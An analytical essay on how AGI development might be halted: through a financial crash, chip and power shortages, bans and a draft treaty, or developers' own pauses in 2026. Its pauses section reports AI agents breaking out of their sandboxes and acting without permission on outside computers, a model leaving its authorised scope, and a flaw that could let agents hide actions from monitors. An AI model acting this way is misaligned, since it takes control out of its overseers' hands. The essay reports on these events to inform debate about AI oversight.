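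Google is less exposed to a crash than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it can pay for DeepMind's research with advertising profits. The hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash, according to a Moody's official cited by 凤凰网. Their shareholders might still demand cuts, but at least one company would probably still be able to train frontier models after a crash.

It would also be hard for a crash to undo much progress, because compute for frontier training has been growing fivefold a year. A 90% cut would return the largest training runs to their size about 17 months earlier, and researchers would still have every improvement in algorithms made since then. The greater loss would be the later growth in compute that the crash prevented.

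Some of that loss would be temporary, because bankruptcy changes who owns a data centre without destroying it. Creditors would sell or rent out the chips cheaply, as happened with fibre-optic cable after the telecoms crash of 2001, which would help university groups and new companies that can't afford today's prices. But chips become outdated faster than cable, because each new generation does more work for the same electricity, so the benefit would fade within several years.

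A crash while models were still improving would therefore probably cause a delay of a few years. A crash during a technical stall could resemble the earlier AI winters, because investors would have no new results to bring them back. The evidence to December 2026 suggests that progress is not stalling, but 凤凰网 reports that the IMF also worries that AI systems running out of control or carrying out destructive cyberattacks could shake investors' confidence. That could happen because the models were improving.

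### Chips and memory

Almost two-thirds of the recent increase in trade in computing hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea, according to IMF figures in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's best AI chips. Much of the packaging, which joins the processors to their memory, also takes place there. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

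A Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan could cut off most of the supply of advanced chips within weeks. TSMC's factories there need imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts, and safe shipping for their chips. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel make advanced chips elsewhere, but they could not replace the lost output quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, assuming the equipment and experienced engineers are available. A war would also cause the financial crash described above, because the companies that had borrowed to fill data centres with chips would have none to install.

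Natural disasters have done much less damage so far. A strong earthquake in April 2024 interrupted TSMC's production for days rather than months. An earthquake that wrecked several factories at once would be more serious, but TSMC would still have its engineers and designs, and its customers would have a strong incentive to help pay for rebuilding.

Memory is a separate bottleneck. To produce each token, an AI chip has to read many of the model's weights from memory, so the speed of the memory limits the speed of the chip. Developers use stacks of high-bandwidth memory placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. As these companies have shifted production to memory for AI, memory of all kinds has become scarce and expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI describes the rise in its hardware costs as unprecedented.

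A shortage like this slows growth but doesn't stop work. High prices push out the buyers who value memory least, such as makers of cheap phones, while AI developers are usually among those willing to pay most. High prices also give memory makers a reason to build factories. 凤凰网 reports on an IMF scenario in which chipmakers can't keep up with demand for AI, so inflation and interest rates rise for a while and productivity gains arrive later.

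The war in the Middle East kept oil above $100 a barrel for much of 2026, yet the IMF slightly raised its forecast for world growth, largely because companies kept investing in AI, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). This shows that the AI industry can absorb a severe rise in energy costs. It shows much less about how a war in Taiwan would affect the industry, because the fighting has been thousands of kilometres from Taiwan's chip factories.

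### Electricity and local limits

No country is likely to run out of electricity for AI altogether. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, about 0.2% of American consumption. It is harder to supply one site with a gigawatt, which is enough for a large city. The site needs power lines, transformers and often its own power station, and buyers can wait years for these.

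Companies get round electricity shortages by installing gas generators and batteries, building where power is already available, or dividing a training run among several sites. These measures add expense, but electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre compared with the chips. An owner who has spent tens of billions on chips would pay several times the normal price for power rather than leave the chips idle.

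Local opposition can also slow construction. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and officials can respond by refusing connections or permits. A pause in approvals in Texas, which has become one of the main sites for very large data centres, would delay new projects while companies looked elsewhere. Data centres already running could continue to operate, and unlike a law against training AI, the pause would not stop anyone from using them to build AGI.

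If many states and countries adopted such limits together, developers would run short of places to build. Growth in compute might then come only from replacing old chips at existing sites with newer ones, which do more calculation per unit of electricity.

### What existing chips and models would still allow

If no new AI chips arrived for several years, developers would still have the chips already installed, most of which would be fairly new. If the world's stock of AI compute triples every year, two-thirds of it is always less than a year old. If a tenth of the remaining chips then failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years, which is longer than it should take to build new factories.

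Half of the stock would be plenty for frontier training if its owners used it for that. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so half of even that year's total would have been at least 2.5 times what they had. In a shortage, chips would go to the highest bidders or to those whom governments favoured, and some governments might well favour AGI developers, especially in wartime.

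It is less clear how much progress people could make without new chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would still grow 2.7-fold a year even if a tenth of the chips failed each year. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments grows, so progress would stop soon after chips stopped arriving. The actual rate would probably be between the two. Researchers could still run new experiments every day on the chips they had, but later discoveries may need larger experiments.

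Published model weights would let people outside the big companies keep doing some of this work. Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have released the weights of strong models, and nobody can recall the copies. Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. With a few such servers, a group could run the model, train it further on particular tasks, or use it to write and test new training methods. The group could not pretrain a much larger model, which takes tens of thousands of chips for months.

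If the most advanced chip factories were lost, developers could still train large models on chips from older factories. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on a type of chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, and manufacturers in several countries can make chips that are roughly as good or slightly worse. Training on them would take more chips and more electricity, so developers might fall years behind where they would have been.

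A hardware shortage would end AGI development only if it outlasted the existing chips and people remained unable or unwilling to make more. A war confined to Taiwan would be unlikely to cause such a shortage. It would take something like a nuclear war or a pandemic that destroyed industry across several continents and killed most of the people who knew how to run it. Survivors would need food, fuel and medicine long before they needed AI chips, and even simple chips depend on pure chemicals, precision machinery and reliable power. The halt might last for generations, but if any designs and research papers survived, people could later start again with much more knowledge than researchers had in the 1950s.

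## Prohibition by law or treaty

Governments could end AGI development even if developers still had money, chips and working methods. They would have to define the forbidden work clearly enough for courts to enforce the ban, find out who was doing it, punish them severely enough to outweigh the profits, and persuade or force other countries to do the same. By December 2026 no country had passed such a law, but legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills, and a research institute had drafted a complete treaty.

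### Bills to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the think tank that Aguirre runs, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* notes that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, signed too. Because the statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, the signatories were asking for a pause, though possibly a very long one. They didn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how the prohibition would be enforced. The statement also covers only superintelligence, so a company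 could comply in full and still build AGI.

Andrea Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, drafted a British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament on 8 September 2026. In ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system counts as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Human-level ability isn't part of this definition, so a system that could do every office job as well as a person would be legal if it posed no such threat.

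Other parts of the draft could stop AGI development in Britain anyway. One clause would ban work on automating AI research if the AI systems would shape the research's aims or methods without a person approving each stage in advance. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or for a company a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft also lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Deliberately making a model much better at any of these would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If a skill improved by accident, a court would presume that the developer had run a substantial risk, though prosecutors would still have to show recklessness. Models that are better at programming are usually better at hacking, so anyone training a much more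 capable general model in Britain would probably risk prosecution.

Under the draft law, inspectors could enter company premises and test any AI system there without the company watching. Ministers could order work to stop for six months at a time. After a conviction, the court would normally have to order the destruction of the weights, code and hardware involved. But the law would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom, so Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, could avoid the law by moving enough of its work abroad. The draft would therefore also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and to hold an international meeting on the subject every six months.

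The British government will not back the bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator rather than the government, and very few of these become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel belongs to a group of over 125 parliamentarians who want binding rules on the most powerful AI, but the group makes up less than a tenth of the two Houses. He also wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

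In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and people who broke the law could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

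Whether the permanent ban would cover AGI depends on how the bill defines superintelligence, and the definition has changed between descriptions of the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That is close to a definition of AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already meet it. The press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" human performance in "most domains". Under that wording, a company could lawfully build AGI once the pause ended.

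A developer would have trouble building AGI without violating a ban on superintelligence, because AI systems' abilities are very uneven. A model that has just reached the human level in law may have passed it years earlier in mathematics. By the time a system can do nearly everything as well as people, it will probably do much of it better, and may exceed them in most domains. A ban on superintelligence could therefore cover AGI in practice, but only if regulators tested for superintelligence early and enforced the definition strictly.

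The Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November and plan a wave of AI and data-centre bills from January 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, and it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In September, Trump had just announced that "superintelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" in government documents when he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he seemed not to know the word had a technical meaning.

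The proposals with more support in Congress would control the release or use of models and leave development mostly alone. Freedom Bunker describes talks between senators of both parties on a power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, includes an emergency power to shut systems down and a licensing scheme for the largest developers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. A company that could not release a model might still use it to build the next one. Congress could also restrict the supply of compute. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Like local limits on construction, it would leave existing data centres running.

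### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop development earlier than the bills would, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. People could still use existing AI during the halt, which would last until they could build superintelligence safely. That could take decades.

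The agreement starts with a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The threshold for a ban is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴.

The table shows roughly what training runs of different sizes would require if they lasted 100 days on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. The estimates are based on the assumption that each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, costs about $31,000 and uses as much electricity as an average home.

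| Size of run | Under the draft agreement | Chips needed | Cost of the chips | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Unrestricted up to this size | 2 or 3 | Under $100,000 | 2 or 3 homes |
| 10²⁴ | Illegal above this size | About 230 | About $7 million | About 230 homes |
| 10²⁷, much closer to the 2026 frontier | Illegal | About 230,000 | About $7 billion | About 230,000 homes |

Governments would next have to find the chips. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them at monitored sites. Large data centres are easy to find because they use as much power as a city and companies publicise them. Smaller ones are harder to find, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) relies partly on companies obeying the law and employees reporting those that don't.

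New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher tentatively estimates that about three factories make nearly all AI processors, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, tracked chips would make up most of it within a year.

Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. Groups of chips training one model must keep exchanging large updates to its weights, but groups answering users' questions need little contact with each other. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups, which would make large training runs very inefficient without affecting most ordinary use. These limits would work less well if developers got better at training across distant sites.

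Another method is to rerun random pieces of the work that an owner has declared and compare the results. If a tenth of the pieces are false, n random checks will all miss them with probability 0.9ⁿ, so 44 checks would catch at least one 99% of the time. This method can't detect work on undeclared chips. Chips that reported their own use would be more convenient, but Scher doubts that current chips could resist tampering by a government that owned them.

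Since better algorithms can replace compute, the agreement would also restrict research. Inspectors would interview researchers and sit in on companies' work, and governments would use whistleblowers and spies. Scher estimates that the top AI companies have 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that including hardware companies and others might bring the total to 100,000. He calls this part of the plan a "question mark". Restricting research might also be illegal in the United States, where the constitution protects free speech. American law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the main court case on this rule ended without a binding decision.

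The United States and China would run the agreement together, at least at first. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and face sanctions. As a last resort, members could destroy a country's AI infrastructure, and Scher cites the cyberattack and airstrikes on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. This threat might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons. The agreement would therefore last only as long as both wanted it.

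Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They conceded that the political will did not exist, and that the plan would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and exposing secrets to foreign inspectors.

### What governments have agreed to

Governments have so far adopted nothing close to a ban. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that each company agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its main effect on AGI development may be indirect, since an auditor could warn a board about work it would otherwise miss. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence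 Force", according to Gizmodo.

Axios and Reuters reported that the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government announced any limit on development. Such a channel might still matter later, because the two countries would need a way to raise suspicions about each other's data centres before they could agree on anything like MIRI's plan.

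Other international statements differ on how AI should be governed. In early September, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating AI-specific regulators, according to Forkast. Later that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, as Aguirre recounts in *Statement* (2026). Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies and to bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Countries with no frontier developers could also bar companies, and a group of them with enough customers could make some kinds of development less profitable.

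The US government has already acted against AI models at short notice. Earlier in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos, although it had no specific power to block a model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut everyone off. The government acted because Amazon had told it about a way to get round a model's safeguards, according to Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*.

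That order stopped people from using two models but left Anthropic free to develop others. On 1 September the company released an improved version of Fable, according to 9to5Mac. The episode suggests that a president who wanted to halt frontier training could probably do a lot under existing law before Congress or the courts reacted. Making the halt last would be harder, because companies could sue and the next president could reverse it.

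### Whether a ban would hold

Critics of a ban usually raise China first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A halt that covered only those two countries might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. Miotti replies that a coalition of strong countries could ban superintelligence at home and stop others from building it, through deterrence and Western control of the chip supply. Control of the chip supply does provide leverage, but this weakens as Chinese manufacturers improve. China also has less reason to accept a ban that its rivals designed without it.

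A joint ban is more plausible if both governments believe that nobody can control superintelligence. Scher calls superintelligence "self-destructive" because a system with the wrong goals would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that believed this would gain nothing by secretly building one, but a government that thought it could keep control would do best by cheating while its rival kept the rules, and would expect the rival to think the same. AGI is easier to imagine controlling than superintelligence, and more obviously useful to an army or an economy. An agreement to stop at AGI should therefore be easier to reach than one that also bans AGI, though it would leave both countries much closer to superintelligence.

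A government that cheated could easily hide the 230 chips needed for a training run at MIRI's legal limit, but the model would be far behind those already in use in 2026. To get ahead, it would have to hide closer to the 230,000 chips in the last row of the table, along with their power supply. Satellite images, electricity records and customs data would offer clues. A large state might still disguise such a site as an ordinary data centre, but it would run a serious risk of discovery.

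Better algorithms would slowly remove this protection. If they improved threefold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, then in just over six years a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 10²⁷ today. A few hundred hidden chips could then do what takes a few hundred thousand now. If the ban on research cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, this would take 17 years. The limits on chips therefore depend on the research ban to remain useful for longer, and that ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

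Verifying a ban on AI research is also getting harder. Scher warned in August 2025 that his approach works best while people do most of the research, since inspectors can interview people. A year later, by Anthropic's figures, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research. If AI systems did most AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people use AI for, to find out whether anyone anywhere was asking a capable model for help with the research.

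Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said at a New York Times conference in November 2026 that enforcing a halt would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had just called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models, make them more secure, and train narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrower technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years.

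Hodak's objection is weak against the pause that Hendrycks describes, at least for its first few years. The biggest training runs happen at a few very large sites with few owners, and governments could monitor these much as they monitor nuclear power plants. Every American nuclear plant has resident federal inspectors, and few people would call that a surveillance state. The objection is stronger against MIRI's plan, which covers the work of thousands of researchers and any cluster of chips worth over $500,000. It would also become stronger against Hendrycks's pause as algorithms improved, because governments would eventually have to choose between monitoring many more people and letting the ban lapse.

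David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, worries about a different abuse. He predicts that Democrats will create a federal department that reviews every frontier model before release, and that officials will use it to censor opinions they dislike. This danger exists wherever officials can demand changes to a model before they approve it. A limit on the size of training runs gives them much less opportunity, since they would only have to count the operations used in training.

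A ban would also be hard to sustain because of the economic losses it would cause. It would first crash the value of AI companies and their suppliers, and investors, workers and pension funds would all lobby for its repeal. Hendrycks thinks that the midterm elections showed how strongly American voters feel about AI, and that this gives politicians room to discuss a pause. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for a federal agency that could order one. But this is far from a majority willing to keep a ban for decades when people could easily see the economic losses but not the catastrophe it prevented.

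### Technologies that people have restricted before

Supporters of a ban often point out that countries have given up dangerous technologies before. Hunt notes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The cases below had more mixed results.

| Technology | What stopped, and for how long | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|
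| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling, under a treaty in force since 1975 | A large secret Soviet programme, which Russia admitted in 1992; a smaller one in Iraq |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Some experiments, from July 1974 to February 1975, with strict rules afterwards | None known during the halt; a San Francisco laboratory broke the later rules in 1977 |
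| Human reproductive cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned baby, under national laws, many of them from the late 1990s and early 2000s | Several claims of success, none with evidence |
| CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer) | Nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | Illegal production in eastern China in the 2010s |

The biological weapons treaty is the most worrying precedent for AI. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme just as the treaty came into force, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat for over a decade, though Western governments suspected the truth. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for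 germs. Governments are unlikely to see so little military use for AGI. However, 230,000 AI chips are much harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory.

Recombinant DNA research shows that scientists can stop promising work before it harms anyone. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The following February, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume, and by 1978 bacteria were producing human insulin. But the field was small and mostly government-funded, and researchers lost little by waiting a few months because there was hardly any industry yet. The American government's 2014 pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous lasted about three years, but as Scher points out, it stopped only government funding. A similar pause would barely affect AI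 companies.

Decades after Dolly the sheep was cloned, there is still no good evidence that anyone has produced a cloned baby. But few people want one badly enough to take the risk. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and parents would not accept those odds for a child. The ban on human cloning has therefore hardly been tested, which makes it a weak example of a permanent ban. Gene editing was tested in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite broad agreement among scientists that nobody should yet try it. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. One determined researcher was enough to break that rule, although a frontier AI model still takes far more people and money than he had.

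The phase-out of CFCs is a rarer case, in which the world gave up a profitable product. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. When emissions of one of the gases rose unexpectedly after 2012, monitoring stations traced much of the increase to eastern China, and it stopped within a few years. AI has no equivalent of those stations, though chip factories' records could help detect some violations. AI also involves much more money. Scher puts the CFC market at the time at around $10 billion, while Fortune reported that Nvidia alone had sales of $96.2 billion in the three months to July 2026.

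When governments restricted these four technologies, none offered both a large military advantage and a large commercial one. AGI appears to offer both, so although the precedents show that a ban is possible in principle, they are poor evidence that governments would keep a ban on AGI.

A successful ban might also be temporary. Hunt cites a nuclear treaty of the 1980s as proof that rivals can agree, presumably the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and both countries began to develop such missiles again. Developers who returned to AGI after a long ban might also progress faster than those who had stopped. If chips kept improving for other uses at the present rate, with compute per dollar growing about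 1.5-fold a year, a dollar would buy nearly 58 times as much compute after ten years.

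## Pauses chosen by the developers

Developers could also stop voluntarily. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that covered all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

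No major developer agreed to pause. Altman publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it ignored technical nuance, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Musk founded xAI the same year as the letter. Yet no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 until early 2024, so anyone judging by releases alone could have concluded that the industry had paused.

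By September 2026 Altman had changed his position and told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing frontier development, possibly together with its rivals, though he admitted that some might refuse. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI had also just been through its first pause.

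### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some work after AI agents broke out of the closed environments where the company trained and tested them and, in some cases, acted without permission on outside computers. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a software service that it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then reviewed the affected work item by item and restarted what they considered safe.

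OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes it in the past tense. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI placed tighter restrictions on Astra, a model it had not yet released, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its own safety rules. It slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

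OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements while holding back some smaller experiments. The requirements included AI monitors that check a model's internal activity and its actions. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. The monitoring takes substantial compute, about a fifth as much as running the models it covers. But OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them, and it would not tell the Guardian when the slowdown had started or would end.

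Anthropic paused a narrower range of work at around the same time. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Training in other environments could continue. Anthropic decided which environments were too risky and when to use them again, and outsiders had only its own account of the pause.

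OpenAI's September pause was wider. From 20 September the company stopped training, evaluating and internally running its most capable models wherever they used tools, a term it defined broadly. Customers could still use its products. Before restarting, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and cut the environments off from the internet. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even if all progress had stopped for those 11 days, the time horizon of OpenAI's best model would have been only about 7% shorter as a result, assuming it doubles every 3.6 months.

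The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

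During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls this one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing development because it could not trust a model's behaviour. But cancelling a release doesn't stop development, and OpenAI alone would decide when the model or a successor was fit to release.

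Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The choice was not entirely voluntary, since the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access.

In Anthropic's latest delay, the company moved the start of a model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, Amodei said on 30 November. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic continued small-scale research and product releases, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

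Anthropic had also moved several dozen technical employees into safety and similar work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the team that runs its models. It was moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Pretraining will start when Anthropic is satisfied with its own preparations, and Amodei says the company will wait beyond January if it isn't.

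### Pacing and the waiting period

Amodei calls what he wants "pacing", which is milder than a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes an analogy by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, in which a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not strapping a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour.

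In his November essay Amodei set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they release a model, and also whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test and audit models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
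3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports most of this on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks the government should be able to block models, but he expects its decisions to be disputed because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Instead of the fifth principle, he would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which regulators could do without judging how dangerous each model is.

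The waiting period in the fourth principle would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. People would have that time to study a new model before it helped to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, for models that advance the frontier, but it can still use a new model for safety and security research during that time. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research. It is often unclear whether research improves safety or capability. For instance, a better way to stop a model cheating in training may make the model both safer and more capable.

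### How much time a delay buys

Lifland used the group's forecasting model to estimate how far each measure would postpone dangerous AI. The figures are medians.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
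| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay probably gains so little time because it happens once and holds up only one stage of the work. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers can look for better methods, train existing models further and use those models in their research. When pretraining starts, they can apply what they have learned, so most of the six weeks isn't lost.

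A waiting period slows recursive self-improvement. Under the longer version, researchers would always work with a model two or three months behind the best one. This matters little while people do most of the research, but more as AI takes over. Slower research also delays the next model, which then has its own waiting period, so the delays accumulate. In Lifland's figures, the automation of AI research is delayed by about one waiting period and the automation of white-collar work by up to two.

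His assumptions favour the waiting period. He supposes that the longer version starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's text covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. For the 14-day estimate, he also assumes that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, although Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

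Lifland also has doubts about the numbers, because the medians come from very wide distributions and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The group's model did not predict the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The ranking is more reliable, because even if the pretraining delay had ten times the estimated effect, it would still add less than a month.

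Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland instead measures the delay against the arrival of dangerous AI. But if Lifland is roughly right, the delay also set Anthropic back by only a few days of progress, which would make it a small sacrifice even in the race between companies.

### Whether to stop altogether

Altman does not want to stop development, and Amodei calls a stop infeasible and undesirable. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, but the people making that judgement would lose a great deal by changing their minds.

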